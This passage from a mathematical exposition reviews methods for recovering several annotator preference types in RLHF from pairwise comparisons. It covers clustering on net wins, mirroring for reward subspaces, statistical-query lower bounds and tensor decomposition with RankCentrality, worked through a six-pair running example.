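3. Pick an annotator at random and group with them everyone whose cleaned-up row lies within a set distance. Repeat with the remaining annotators until there are $K$ groups, and place any stragglers arbitrarily.
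4. Fit a Bradley-Terry model to each group by maximum likelihood, using the second subsample.

Step 3 uses the distance rule to keep the proof manageable. In their simulations, Wu and colleagues instead use K-means, a standard clustering routine that also serves as a starting point for expectation-maximization.

Most of the improvement over ordinary clustering comes from step 1. A raw vector of comparisons has $n(n-1)/2$ entries, most of them blank. The squared distance between two types' average vectors grows as $m^2/n^2$, but the squared noise in one annotator's vector grows as $m$, so the noise dominates unless $m$ approaches the total number of pairs. Taking net wins divides the squared noise by $n/2$ and keeps most of the distance. This works because a Bradley-Terry answer depends only on a reward difference, and is nearly proportional to it when the difference is small. The $n$ responses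 have only $n-1$ independent reward differences, and net wins project the comparisons onto that smaller space. The proportionality is worst for an annotator who follows a strict ranking without error, and even then the projection keeps about two-thirds of the vector's squared length.

If annotators in the running example compared all 21 pairs, net wins would keep 80% of the squared distance between the two types and only 29% of the squared noise. On the actual chain of six pairs, net wins leave the squared distance unchanged and double the squared noise, because each answer counts towards two responses. They also don't compress the data, since six answers have no more degrees of freedom than the net wins of seven responses. Net wins are worth computing only when each response appears in many different pairs.

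### Separation and the number of comparisons

Wu and colleagues assume that every reward of every type is drawn independently from a uniform distribution of width $b$. They prove that the types are then well separated, so the analyst doesn't have to check this. If $b$ is between some small positive constant and 5, and $n$ is at least of order $\log K$, then with high probability the average net-win vectors of any two types are at least a constant times $m/n$ apart. At $b=5$, the best possible response beats the worst about 99.3% of the time. The upper limit on $b$ looks like an artefact of the proof, since simulations with $b=10$ went at least as well.

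The independence assumption worries me more than the limit on $b$ suggests it should in theory, because real types agree on many things.

Almost everyone prefers a fluent answer to gibberish, even if they disagree about tone. These shared preferences bring the types' reward vectors closer together than independent draws would be, so the guarantee doesn't apply. It also doesn't cover the running example, where the rewards span 6.59 and follow a pattern that random draws would almost never produce.

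Under these assumptions, the limit of $1/\log N$ on the misplaced fraction of each type holds if each type supplies about

$$256\,K\max(n,N)\,\log n\,\log^2 N$$

comparisons. When there are at least as many annotators as responses, this comes to $256K^2\log n\log^2N$ comparisons per annotator. The number each person must answer thus grows with the square of the number of types but hardly at all with the length of the list. No method could manage with fewer than about $n$ comparisons per type or one per annotator, so for small $K$ the rate is optimal up to logarithmic factors.

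The theorem is useful for showing how the required number of comparisons scales, but its constant is too large for deciding how many to collect. With two types, 1,200 annotators and 1,200 responses, the formula requires about 365,000 comparisons from each annotator, roughly half of all possible pairs, and still allows 14% of annotators to be placed in the wrong group. Results in simulations of that size were much better than the formula guarantees. Both methods based on net wins clearly beat spectral clustering of the raw comparisons, and k-means on the raw comparisons never came close to finding the groups.

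### What six answers per annotator reveal

The running example is small enough to do by hand, without net wins. Subtracting the product of the averages, 0.16, from the average products already found gives a covariance of 0.16 for two pairs in the same block and $-0.16$ for two pairs in different blocks. Each answer has variance $1-0.16=0.84$. The whole covariance matrix is therefore

$$0.68\,I+0.16\,ss^\top,\qquad s=(1,1,1,-1,-1,-1).$$

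Its leading eigenvector is $s$, with eigenvalue $0.68+6\times0.16=1.64$, and the other five eigenvalues are all 0.68. The signs of $s$ separate pairs 1 to 3 from pairs 4 to 6, although the calculation isn't told which pairs test accuracy and which test tone. With 600 annotators, each average product has a standard error of about 0.04, so the pattern would be clear in a modest dataset.

The eigenvalue exceeds the others by 0.96, which equals $q_1q_2\lVert P_1-P_2\rVert^2$. When the shares are known to be equal, this gap gives the distance between the two outcome vectors, and the eigenvector gives the direction of their difference. Together with the midpoint, these are enough to recover both vectors.

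Sorting individual annotators is harder. With $A$ and $B$ as before, projecting an annotator's answers onto $s$ gives $2(A-B)$, and the best possible rule assigns annotators by the sign of this score. For a type 1 annotator, the probability is 76.3% that $A>B$, 19.2% that $A=B$ and 4.5% that $A<B$. No way of breaking ties is better than a coin toss, which gets half of them wrong, so the total error is $4.5\%+9.6\%=14.1\%$. By symmetry, the error is the same for type 2.

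That error remains even when the true parameters are known, so adding annotators makes the covariance estimates more accurate but does not reduce the error. It falls to 1.1% with 24 answers per annotator, four on each pair, if all the answers are independent given the type.

### Why a few misplaced annotators do little harm

For step 4, Wu and colleagues prove that the relative error in a group's rewards is at most a constant times the larger of two quantities. The first is the sampling error, which shrinks as the type supplies more comparisons. The second is the number of misplaced annotators divided by the type's size. The constant grows exponentially with $b$, and they suspect this growth is another artefact. The result holds because each comparison has only a bounded effect on a reward in a Bradley-Terry fit, so a small minority of misplaced annotators can't change the estimates much.

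Suppose 14.1% of the annotators in each of the running example's two groups are of the wrong type, and we fit each group's rewards to fresh answers. In the accuracy group, the first response wins 84% of the time on pairs 1 to 3 instead of the true 90%, and 56% of the time on pairs 4 to 6 instead of 50%. The estimated reward steps are 1.69 and 0.23 instead of 2.20 and 0. Each group's main concern is still obvious, but the group looks more moderate than the people it represents. With 1.1% misplaced, the estimated steps are 2.15 and 0.02.

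The algorithm splits the data so that it can compute frequencies from answers it didn't use to group people. Suppose everyone tossed a coin on every pair, so there were no types. If we grouped people by the sign of $A-B$ and computed frequencies from the same answers, one group would seem to pick the first response 66% of the time on pairs 1 to 3 and 34% on pairs 4 to 6, and the other group would show the reverse. Fresh answers would give 50% on every pair.

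Adding annotators doesn't remove the bias caused by assigning some of them to the wrong group. Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Efficient and Accurate Learning of Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models*, make this explicit for annotators who each rank all $n$ responses. They treat every ranking as a long vector of pairwise outcomes, cluster the vectors spectrally, and convert each cluster's win frequencies to rewards by least squares. In their model, the types differ on only $s$ of the responses. The error bound has a part that shrinks as $1/\sqrt N$ in the number of annotators $N$ and, when $s$ is small, a part proportional to $e^{-s^{0.99}}$ that doesn't depend on $N$. The second part becomes negligible only when $s$ grows as some power of $n$. They use the result as a starting point for expectation-maximization, which can assign an annotator of uncertain type partly to each type.

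### Clustering without a Bradley-Terry model

Shah and Song (2018), in *Learning RUMs*, do not assume the Bradley-Terry model. In their model, each annotator has a complete ranking, drawn from their type's distribution, and reveals a random part of it through pairwise comparisons. The algorithm puts the answers in a matrix with one row per annotator, fills missing entries with zeros, removes the small singular values, and links annotators whose resulting rows are close. If the types are far enough apart, this groups every annotator correctly with high probability. The noise can be Gumbel or Gaussian, and its distribution can differ between types. An annotator's answers may also depend on each other, as they do when people try to be consistent, whereas Oh and Shah's tensor method requires answers to be independent given the type.

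This generality requires many comparisons, typically of order $\sqrt K\,n^{5.5}\log n$ in total, or $n^4$ under favourable conditions. For 100 responses, $n^{5.5}$ is a hundred billion. The algorithm's two cut-offs must also fall within ranges that depend on the unknown types, so users would have to set them by trial and error.

Real preference data fall far short of these requirements. *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* (2026) cites a January 2024 dataset of 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three votes each. With so few answers per person and prompts that seldom repeat, two annotators may have no comparison in common, so a matrix of their answers would have no overlapping entries. *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity* (2026) applies the cluster-then-fit idea to language models,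 with one reward model per cluster, but relies on experiments to justify the approach.

### Finding the reward subspace by mirroring

Features offer a way around this, because they make comparisons on different prompts commensurable. As before, let $\Delta$ be the difference between the feature vectors of two responses, let $b_k$ be the weights of type $k$, and let $Y=\pm1$ be the answer. Then

$$\Pr(Y=+1\mid\Delta)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}q_k\,\sigma(b_k\cdot\Delta).$$

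Theorists call this a mixture of linear classifiers. The types' weight vectors span a subspace of at most $K$ dimensions, called the reward subspace, and feature components orthogonal to it don't affect anyone's choices. With two types and 4,096 features, finding this subspace would reduce the unknown weights per type from 4,096 to two.

The natural second moment to try, the average of $Y\Delta\Delta^\top$, contains no information. Swapping the two responses flips the signs of $Y$ and $\Delta$ but leaves $\Delta\Delta^\top$ unchanged, so the product changes sign. If the order is random, the average is therefore zero for any population. Sun, Ioannidis and Montanari (2013) avoid this cancellation in *Learning Mixtures of Linear Classifiers* with a trick they call mirroring.

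They use half of the data to compute $r$, the average of $Y\Sigma^{-1}\Delta$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the features. If the features are Gaussian, $r$ is a weighted sum of the types' vectors $b_k$ with positive weights, a sort of compromise reward. In the other half, they multiply each answer by the sign of $r\cdot\Delta$. For preference data, this is equivalent to reordering each pair so that the first response has the higher compromise reward. The new label $Z$ is $+1$ when the annotator agrees with the compromise reward and $-1$ otherwise. Finally, they transform the features to have unit variance and no correlation, call the result $x$, and average $Zxx^\top$.

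This matrix shows how agreement with the compromise varies with the direction of $x$. Directions that don't affect any type's reward all have the same eigenvalue. The eigenvectors for the $K$ eigenvalues furthest from the median span the reward subspace.

To see what comes out, let accuracy and tone be two of $d$ independent standard normal features. Half the annotators always choose the more accurate response and half the more polite one. The compromise weighs the two qualities equally. When the same response is better on both, everyone agrees with the compromise. When the qualities conflict, one type agrees and the other doesn't, so $Z$ averages zero. In the accuracy–tone plane, the matrix is

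$$\begin{pmatrix}1/2 & 1/\pi\\ 1/\pi & 1/2\end{pmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues 0.82 and 0.18, and every other direction has eigenvalue 0.5. The plane stands out clearly. But the two eigenvectors are "accuracy plus tone" and "accuracy minus tone", and neither is the reward of any annotator.

This is typical of second moments. Types enter the matrix through a sum of outer products, which can be split in many ways. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular unit vectors, rotating both by the same angle within their plane leaves $uu^\top+vv^\top$ unchanged. In this symmetric example, one could work back from the eigenvalues to the individual vectors if the types had equal shares and the answers were noiseless, but in general finding them requires further information, such as third moments.

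Sun and colleagues prove that the probability of missing the subspace by more than a small angle $\varepsilon$ is at most $C_1\exp(-C_2N\varepsilon^2/d)$, where $N$ counts the answers, one from each annotator. Strictly, the bound covers the part of the subspace perpendicular to $r$, and $r$ supplies the remaining direction. The amount of data needed grows in proportion to $d$, as it does when fitting a single reward vector. The theorem assumes that the features are Gaussian with the same distribution for every type, that the $b_k$ are linearly independent, and that there are fewer than half as many types as features. Linear independence rules out two exactly opposed groups, for which $r$ can vanish. $C_2$ depends on the unknown types, so no one can use the theorem to calculate in advance how much data is enough.

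### Subspaces from two linked answers

With two answers per annotator, the reward subspace can be found by averaging. In *Meta-learning for mixed linear regression*, Kong, Somani and colleagues (2020) use numerical answers, such as scores, and average $Y_1Y_2x_1x_2^\top$ over pairs of answers from the same annotator. The result is $\sum_kq_kb_kb_k^\top$, whose range is the reward subspace. For binary answers and Gaussian features, each type's average of $Yx$ is a positive multiple of $b_k$, so the same calculation gives this sum with a positive factor on each term. Opposed types now reinforce each other, since $(-b)(-b)^\top=bb^\top$.

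Kong and colleagues then locate the subspace using annotators with as few as two answers each, and about $dK^2$ answers in total suffice. A smaller panel of about $K^{1.5}$ annotators, each giving about $\sqrt K$ answers, is enough to form clusters within the subspace. The clusters give rough reward vectors, and about $\log K$ answers from any other annotator are then enough to classify that annotator. These rates leave out logarithmic factors and a steep dependence on separation, and the theorem covers only regression. Still, using both kinds of annotator suits RLHF, where a company could combine a small paid panel with many occasional users.

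### Computing time as against data

*SQ Lower Bounds for Learning Mixtures of Linear Classifiers* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Sun, 2023) gives evidence that no efficient general method exists for anonymous binary answers with many types. In its deliberately simple model, the features are independent standard normals, the $K$ types have equal shares and unit weight vectors $b_k$, and every answer is the sign of $b_k\cdot x$, without noise. Each draw supplies one answer. The separation $\delta$ is the smallest distance between any type's vector and another's, or the negative of another's.

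Their bound applies to statistical-query algorithms, which never inspect individual data points. Such an algorithm asks for the average of some bounded function of $x$ and $Y$ and receives it to within a chosen tolerance. Many standard learning methods fit this description. For $\delta$ between $K^{-1/10}$ and 1, any such algorithm that learns the distribution of the data to within a small multiple of $\delta/K$ must either make at least $2^{d^{\Omega(1)}}$ queries or use a tolerance as fine as

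$$d^{-\mathrm{poly}(1/\delta)\log K}.$$

Estimating an average that precisely takes a huge number of samples. Yet with unlimited computing time, about $dK/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to learn the distribution to within $\varepsilon$. So a dataset of reasonable size may determine the answer, but every algorithm of this kind needs far more data or far more time to find it. Known algorithms roughly match the bound, so algorithms in this class can't improve much.

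The hard cases are populations whose types cancel out in low-degree averages. For example, suppose there are five types whose vectors point in evenly spaced directions around a plane. Then the average of $Y$ times any polynomial in $x$ of degree below five is zero, exactly as it would be if people answered at random. The types first affect these averages at degree five, and with 4,096 features there are about $10^{16}$ averages of that degree to search. The proof builds similar arrangements in more dimensions, where many types can cancel out while their vectors stay far apart.

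The bound does not apply to mirroring, because mirroring assumes linearly independent vectors, which five vectors in a plane are not, and because it estimates only the subspace. The bound also does not apply to methods that use two linked answers. In the five-type example, the sum of the $b_kb_k^\top$ is a multiple of the identity on the plane, so the average of $Y_1Y_2x_1x_2^\top$ identifies the plane directly. The bound matters little for two or three types, since known algorithms run in time polynomial in $d$ for fixed $K$.

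The statistical-query bound also doesn't rule out every algorithm. In the neighbouring problem of mixed linear regression, different mixtures can agree on all moments up to degree $2K-1$, which forces moment methods to take time exponential in $K$. Chen, Li and Song (2019), in *Learning Mixtures of Linear Regressions in Subexponential Time via Fourier Moments*, reduced the exponent to about $\sqrt K$ by using the Fourier transform of projected data. Their result doesn't refute the statistical-query bound, which concerns a different problem and a broader class of algorithms, but it is a reason not to assume that one technique's limits apply to all algorithms for a problem.

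### Which assumptions embeddings break

In RLHF, the features usually come from a response's embedding, which is a language model's internal representation of the response. There is no particular reason to expect the differences between embeddings to be Gaussian. Two versions of the same explanation differ in small ways, while a refusal and a full answer differ in a large and distinctive way, so the differences probably contain clusters and outliers.

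This can bias mirroring even with a single type. Suppose two responses differ in accuracy by $\pm1$ or $\pm2$, with all four values equally likely. A response that is more accurate by 1 is longer by 2 units, and one that is more accurate by 2 is shorter by 1 unit. Accuracy and length then have equal variance and zero correlation. Annotators care only about accuracy, with a reward of 2.2 per unit. The average of $Y$ times the accuracy difference is 1.38, and the average of $Y$ times the length difference is 0.31. The compromise direction $r$ therefore gives length 23% of the weight it gives accuracy, when it should give length none, and more data won't help. Sun and colleagues expect their theorem to extend to features that rescaling makes uncorrelated. These features are already uncorrelated, so the theorem needs a stronger condition. Rotational symmetry after rescaling would be enough. An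 ordinary Bradley-Terry fit would correctly give length no weight, because it assumes nothing about how the features are distributed.

High dimension is also a problem for mirroring, which inverts the covariance matrix of the features. If some of the 4,096 directions hardly vary in the data, the inversion magnifies their noise. The theory also assumes fixed features and rewards that are linear in them. Training the whole reward model changes the features, so a subspace computed beforehand may no longer be the right one. When users write their own prompts, the distribution of $\Delta$ differs between types, which also breaks the calculation with two linked answers.

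RLHF researchers still use a subspace but have mostly changed how they estimate it. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) gives each group its own linear reward on top of a shared feature extractor, and learns from data already sorted into groups. *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF* (2025) measures diversity by the singular values of a matrix of differences between users' parameters. If the first few dominate, users differ along only a few directions, and a low-rank model can capture those differences. Both approaches need data that identifies which user or group gave each answer. A spectral estimate can still be useful as a first step. In simulations by Sun and colleagues, restricting expectation-maximization to the estimated subspace improved its predictions and left fewer poor solutions for it to get stuck in.

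## Tensor decomposition from three answers per annotator

Second moments determine only the plane that contains the types' vectors, and adding third moments determines the vectors' positions within it. Oh and Shah use both in an algorithm that takes linked pairwise answers and returns the share and rewards of every type. The algorithm first estimates each share $q_k$ and outcome vector $P_k$ by decomposing a tensor, which is a table of numbers with three indices. It then converts each outcome vector to rewards with RankCentrality, a random-walk method. Jain and Oh (2013), in *Learning Mixtures of Discrete Product Distributions using Spectral Decompositions*, had developed the tensor phase for people who answer every question, and Oh and Shah extended it to people who answer only a few.

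### Averages of two and three linked answers

Record each annotator's answers as a vector of length $L$, with $+1$ or $-1$ for each pair answered and 0 for the rest. An annotator's answers are independent given the type, so averages of their products estimate

$$M_2=\sum_k q_k\,P_k\otimes P_k,\qquad M_3=\sum_k q_k\,P_k\otimes P_k\otimes P_k .$$

The entry of $M_3$ for pairs $i$, $j$ and $l$ is $\sum_k q_kP_{ki}P_{kj}P_{kl}$. Because of the zeros, the raw averages are too small. If each annotator answers $m$ pairs picked at random, the raw averages must be divided by the chance that one annotator answers all the pairs involved, which is

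$$\frac{m(m-1)}{L(L-1)}\ \text{ for } M_2,\qquad \frac{m(m-1)(m-2)}{L(L-1)(L-2)}\ \text{ for } M_3 .$$

With $m=2$, the chance of observing an entry of $M_3$ is zero, so each annotator has to answer at least three pairs. Oh and Shah's theorem doesn't state this requirement, and its formula for the required number of annotators gives a finite value even for $m=1$.

The published pseudocode uses the raw averages, and the correction appears only in the proofs. With three answers on six pairs, the two chances are 0.2 and 0.05. Leaving them out in the running example would give each type a share of 1.6 and shrink the outcome vectors to a quarter of their length.

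Two answers from the same annotator can be enough when known features vary freely. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, assuming the analyst can find two responses that differ in any chosen direction. They add that the number of people needed to estimate any given moment is polynomial in the number of features and in the accuracy. However, their estimator produces moments rather than a list of types, and a fixed benchmark of comparisons doesn't let the analyst choose directions freely.

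### Entries that no annotator can supply

The next step needs the diagonal of $M_2$, which we can't observe in the data. In the running example, the diagonal entries should be 0.32, but squaring the answers gives 1. If we used 1, the two leading eigenvalues would both be 1.64 instead of 0.96, and the later steps would give each type a share of about 2.5 even if the third moment were exact.

Jain and Oh recover the diagonal using the fact that $M_2$ has rank $K$, so it is a product $UV^\top$ of two matrices with $K$ columns each. Their procedure, alternating minimization, sets the diagonal to zero and takes the top $K$ eigenvectors as a first guess at one factor. It then fits the other factor by least squares, using only the off-diagonal entries, and alternates between the two factors until the product converges. The diagonal of the final product is the estimate. In the running example, a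 single least-squares step gives 0.32.

This works because each block in the example has rank one and covers three pairs. A diagonal entry $d$ must satisfy $d\times0.32=0.32\times0.32$, so $d=0.32$. With only two pairs per quality, the rank-one condition would require only that a block's two diagonal entries multiply to 0.1024. Entries of 0.2 and 0.512 would then fit the second moments as well as 0.32 and 0.32, however many annotators took part.

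More generally, the information in $M_2$ must not be concentrated on a few pairs. Suppose a type has a strong opinion on one pair and none on any other. Its contribution to $M_2$ is a single diagonal entry, exactly where nothing can be observed. The theorem measures concentration by the incoherence

$$\mu=\sqrt{L/K}\;\max_i\lVert U_i\rVert,$$

where $U_i$ is row $i$ of the matrix of eigenvectors. It ranges from 1, when all pairs matter equally, to $\sqrt{L/K}$. The running example has $\mu=1$.

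*Tensor Decompositions for Learning Latent Variable Models* (Anandkumar, Ge and colleagues, 2012) describes another approach, which avoids the missing entries by splitting the questions into three groups and multiplying only answers from different groups, so that no answer is multiplied by itself. Each group must then distinguish the types on its own. In the running example, the groups $\{1,4\}$, $\{2,5\}$ and $\{3,6\}$ would work, since each has one pair about accuracy and one about tone. Assigning each of the six pairs to a group at random would produce a suitable split only 5% of the time. With hundreds of pairs and low incoherence, a random split almost always works.

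### Whitening

Once the diagonal is filled in, $M_2$ in the running example has two eigenvalues of 0.96 and four of zero. Since the two are equal, any two perpendicular unit vectors in the plane of $P_1$ and $P_2$ are valid eigenvectors, and software may return any of them. Suppose it returns

$$u_1=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}(1,1,1,1,1,1),\qquad u_2=\tfrac{1}{\sqrt6}(1,1,1,-1,-1,-1).$$

These are the average of the two types and the contrast between them, and neither is the outcome vector of any annotator.

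The next step rescales the plane so that $M_2$ becomes the identity matrix. Let $U$ hold the $K$ eigenvectors, let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of their eigenvalues, and set $W=UD^{-1/2}$. Then $W^\top M_2W=I$, which we can also write as

$$\sum_k v_kv_k^\top=I,\qquad v_k=\sqrt{q_k}\,W^\top P_k .$$

After whitening, the outer products of the $K$ vectors $v_k$ in $K$ dimensions sum to the identity, so the vectors must be perpendicular unit vectors. The original outcome vectors could have any lengths and angles, but whitening leaves only a rotation unknown, which second moments can't determine.

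Applying $W$ to each index of $M_3$ gives a much smaller tensor, of size $K\times K\times K$:

$$T=\sum_k \frac{1}{\sqrt{q_k}}\;v_k\otimes v_k\otimes v_k .$$

In the running example, $W^\top P_1=(1,1)$ and $W^\top P_2=(1,-1)$. The unit vectors are $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$, and each has weight $1/\sqrt{0.5}=1.414$.

$M_3$ also has missing entries, wherever an index repeats. Jain and Oh find the small tensor $T$ that best reproduces the observable entries of $M_3$, without filling in the missing ones. This is an ordinary least-squares problem. With two types and six pairs, $T$ has four distinct unknowns and $M_3$ has 20 distinct observable entries, one for each combination of three different pairs.

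### Finding the types in the whitened tensor

Someone who has only the data knows $T$ as a table of numbers. Here the entries $T_{111}$, $T_{122}$, $T_{212}$ and $T_{221}$ are 1 and the rest are zero. The tensor power method finds the components by starting from a random vector, multiplying $T$ by it twice, rescaling the result to length one and repeating. For this tensor, one step is

$$(x,y)\;\longrightarrow\;(x^2+y^2,\;2xy),\ \text{ rescaled.}$$

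If $y/x$ starts at 0.1, it becomes 0.20, 0.38, 0.67, 0.92 and then 0.997, so the vector converges to $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, which belongs to type 1. If the ratio starts negative, the vector converges to the one for type 2. The same procedure would not work on the whitened second moment, which is the identity and so leaves every vector unchanged.

A start with $y$ exactly zero also stays at $(1,0)$. Translated back into answers, this direction is proportional to $(0.4,0.4,0.4,0.4,0.4,0.4)$, the pooled vector. The pooled vector is a fixed point whatever the types and shares, but it is unstable. Anandkumar and colleagues prove that the starting points from which the method fails to reach a true component have measure zero.

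The weights and directions then give the parameters:

$$q_k=\frac{1}{\lambda_k^2},\qquad P_k=\lambda_k\,UD^{1/2}v_k,$$

where $\lambda_k$ is the weight of component $k$. A weight of 1.414 gives a share of 0.5, and the two directions give $(0.8,0.8,0.8,0,0,0)$ and $(0,0,0,0.8,0.8,0.8)$, the original outcome vectors.

Tensor decomposition works even when the types have equal shares. Rearranging $T$ into a $K\times K^2$ matrix and computing its singular value decomposition is faster, but equal shares give equal weights, and the matrix then does not determine the directions, just as $M_2$ did not.

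A tensor estimated from a sample generally doesn't split exactly into perpendicular components. The robust version of the power method tries many random starts, keeps the vector with the largest weight, subtracts its component from the tensor and repeats on the remainder. If the estimated tensor is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, and $\varepsilon$ is below a constant times the smallest weight divided by $K$, each direction is within $8\varepsilon/\lambda_k$ of the truth, where $\lambda_k$ is the component's weight, and each weight is within $5\varepsilon$. Anandkumar and colleagues show that errors don't accumulate with each subtraction.

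### From outcome vectors to rewards

On the running example's chain, the log-odds formula alone converts $P_k$ to rewards, one pair at a time. When the compared pairs form loops, noisy estimates can contradict one another. For example, the estimated step from $y_1$ to $y_2$ plus the step from $y_2$ to $y_3$ may not equal the step from $y_1$ to $y_3$. The RankCentrality algorithm reconciles these estimates. *Rank Centrality* (Negahban, Oh and Shah, 2012) introduced it for a single population.

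Imagine a walker moving among the responses. From response $i$, the walker considers each response that annotators compared with $i$, each with probability $1/d_{\max}$, where $d_{\max}$ is the largest number of comparison partners any response has. The walker then moves to response $j$ with the probability that the type prefers $j$ to $i$, and otherwise stays. Over a long walk, the share of time spent at each response is proportional to its weight $w_i=e^{r(i)}$. To see why, note that under Bradley-Terry

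$$w_i\cdot\frac{w_j}{w_i+w_j}=w_j\cdot\frac{w_i}{w_i+w_j},$$

so with these weights the traffic from $i$ to $j$ exactly balances the traffic back.

For type 1 in the running example, the walker moves from $y_2$ to $y_1$ with probability $0.9/2=0.45$ and from $y_1$ to $y_2$ with probability 0.05. At balance, it therefore spends nine times as much time at $y_1$ as at $y_2$. Continuing down the chain gives weights proportional to $729, 81, 9, 1, 1, 1, 1$, whose logarithms are the rewards 6.59, 4.39, 2.20, and 0 for the other four.

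Negahban and colleagues prove that, for randomly chosen pairs, slightly more than order $n\log n$ comparisons are enough, and that no method can succeed with fewer than about $n\log n$. In their simulations with 400 items, their method's error was about the same as that of maximum likelihood. Ranking items by their fraction of wins did worse, and more comparisons per pair never eliminated its error. But their method can overfit. On NASCAR results from 2002, it ranked P. J. Jones and Scott Pruett first and second, although each had entered only one race. Adding a small constant to the win counts prevents this.

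The mixture algorithm has no win counts, only the estimated vector $\hat P_k$. Oh and Shah clip its entries to the range from $-1$ to $+1$. An entry of exactly $+1$ means the walker never moves from the winner to the loser, which can push the loser's weight to zero and its reward to minus infinity. Clipping at, say, $\pm0.98$ would be a sensible precaution.

Oh and Shah also had to change the analysis, because the original proof assumes independent comparisons, while the entries of $\hat P_k$ all come from one decomposition and have related errors. They prove a version that requires only that the total error in the walk's transition probabilities be small.

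### The theorem and its conditions

Write $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_K$ for the largest and smallest nonzero eigenvalues of $M_2$. The theorem has three conditions:

1. $M_2$ has rank $K$.
2. The number of pairs satisfies $L\ge C'K^{3.5}\mu^6(\sigma_1/\sigma_K)^{4.5}$ for some large constant $C'$.
3. The graph that joins every two compared responses is connected.

Under these conditions, for any sufficiently small $\varepsilon$, the algorithm estimates every share to within $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

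$$N\ge C''\,\frac{K L^4\log(L/\delta)}{q_{\min}\,\sigma_1^2\,\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac1{m^2}+\frac{\sigma_1}{mL}+\frac{K^4\sigma_1^4}{\sigma_K^5}\right).$$

The relative error of each type's weight vector is then at most a constant times

$$\varepsilon\,\frac{b^{5/2}}{\xi}\,\frac{d_{\max}}{d_{\min}}\sqrt{\frac{K\,q_{\max}\,\sigma_1}{q_{\min}}} .$$

Here $q_{\min}$ and $q_{\max}$ are the smallest and largest shares, and $d_{\min}$ is the smallest number of comparison partners. The table explains the other quantities.

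| Quantity | Meaning | Running example |
|---|---|---|
| $\sigma_1/\sigma_K$ | How unequal the nonzero eigenvalues of $M_2$ are | 1 |
| $\mu$ | How concentrated the information is on a few pairs | 1 |
| $b$ | Largest ratio between two weights of the same type | 729 |
| $d_{\max}/d_{\min}$ | How unevenly the comparisons are spread over responses | 2 |
| $\xi$ | Spectral gap of the comparison graph | 0 |

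The rank condition requires the outcome vectors to be linearly independent, so no type's outcome vector can be a weighted sum of the others. This condition is needed because whitening divides by the square root of every eigenvalue it keeps.

The spectral gap $\xi$ describes how quickly the position of a walker who steps to a random neighbour becomes nearly independent of the starting point. If a single compared pair joins two clusters of responses, the walker rarely crosses between them and the gap is small. An error on that pair also shifts every reward in one cluster relative to the other. About $n\log n$ randomly chosen pairs are enough to avoid such bottlenecks and keep the gap from being small.

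The running example has ideal second moments, but the theorem does not cover it. The proof compares RankCentrality's random walk with a simpler one that moves at every step. On a chain, the simpler walk always alternates between odd-numbered and even-numbered responses, which makes $\xi$ zero. RankCentrality's own walk sometimes stays in place, so the algorithm still works. Having annotators also compare $y_1$ with $y_3$ would break the alternation, but the theorem also requires at least $11.3\,C'$ pairs, and six are enough only if $C'$ is at most about one half.

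The condition on $\sigma_1/\sigma_K$ is more troublesome for RLHF, because annotators agree about so much. Suppose we add 12 pairs to the running example on which both types pick the first response with probability 0.9. The eigenvalues become 8.64 and 0.96, a ratio of 9, and the required number of pairs rises from $11.3\,C'$ to about $10^6\,C'$. The smaller eigenvalue, which reflects the difference between the types, hasn't changed. Jain and Oh acknowledge that all methods of this kind need a moderate ratio and that a larger one doesn't necessarily make the problem harder. It would be reasonable to leave pairs on which the types agree out of the tensor phase. They are easy to identify, because answers to them have no covariance with answers to other pairs, and the pooled frequency gives every type's entry directly.

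A small relative error in the weights can also correspond to large errors in the rewards. Type 1's weight vector in the running example has length 734, nearly all of it from $y_1$. An error of 1% of that length could increase the weight of $y_4$ from 1 to 8.3, which would raise its reward by 2.1, or reduce the weight to almost zero. The guarantee therefore limits the reward errors for the best responses but does little to limit them for the bad ones.

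### How many annotators

For types of similar size with well-separated outcome vectors, Oh and Shah summarize the requirement as

$$N \text{ of order } K^{3.5}\,n^3(\log n)^4,\qquad K \text{ well below } n^{2/7},$$

with about $n\log n$ compared pairs. Two types and 50 responses give $11.3\times125{,}000\times234$, or about $3.3\times10^8$ annotators before any constants. The dataset of 90,000 users mentioned earlier is more than three thousand times smaller. The limit on types is tight as well. For 50 responses $n^{2/7}$ is 3.1, and it takes 280 responses before it reaches five. The theorem's achievement was to show that the requirement grows polynomially, when it was unclear that any efficient algorithm existed. It can't serve as a budget.

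The exponent on $K$ also looks too optimistic. It follows if every nonzero eigenvalue of $M_2$ is proportional to $L$ regardless of $K$, but these eigenvalues sum to at most $L$, so the smallest can't exceed $L/K$. With eigenvalues of that size, the theorem gives an exponent of 5.5. The correction is a factor of $K^2$, which is 4 for two types and 100 for ten.

The summary also omits the dependence on $b$, the largest ratio between two weights within a type. The bound on the number of annotators grows as $b^5$. In Oh and Shah's worked illustration, all weights lie between 1 and 2, so the best response beats the worst with probability at most 2/3. If a type chooses one response over another with probability 0.9 on even a single pair, $b$ is at least 9, and the bound is at least about 1,800 times larger than at $b = 2$.

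With this method, longer sessions can reduce the number of annotators by more than the proportional saving that the first section noted for the same illustration. The 60/40 population matches the running example in its first and second moments and differs only in the third, by 0.026 for every combination of three pairs. An annotator who answers three pairs supplies one such combination, and one who answers all six supplies 20. If the second moments are already known, telling the populations apart by two standard errors takes about 5,900 annotators with three answers each (17,600 answers in total), but only about 630 with six (3,800 answers). The theorem doesn't reflect this gain because its proof bounds the noise in the third moment by the most that one annotator could contribute, so the last term in its formula doesn't depend on $m$.

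### Two opposed types

The rank condition excludes the simplest kind of disagreement. Suppose half the annotators have outcome vector $P$ and half have $-P$. Then

$$M_2=\tfrac12PP^\top+\tfrac12(-P)(-P)^\top=PP^\top,\qquad M_3=\tfrac12P^{\otimes3}-\tfrac12P^{\otimes3}=0,$$

where $P^{\otimes3}$ is short for $P\otimes P\otimes P$. The second moment has rank one instead of two, and the third moment vanishes. An analyst who asks for two types would find a second eigenvalue made entirely of sampling noise, and whitening would magnify that noise until it looked as important as $P$. Unequal shares would bring back the third moment, but $M_2$ would still be $PP^\top$.

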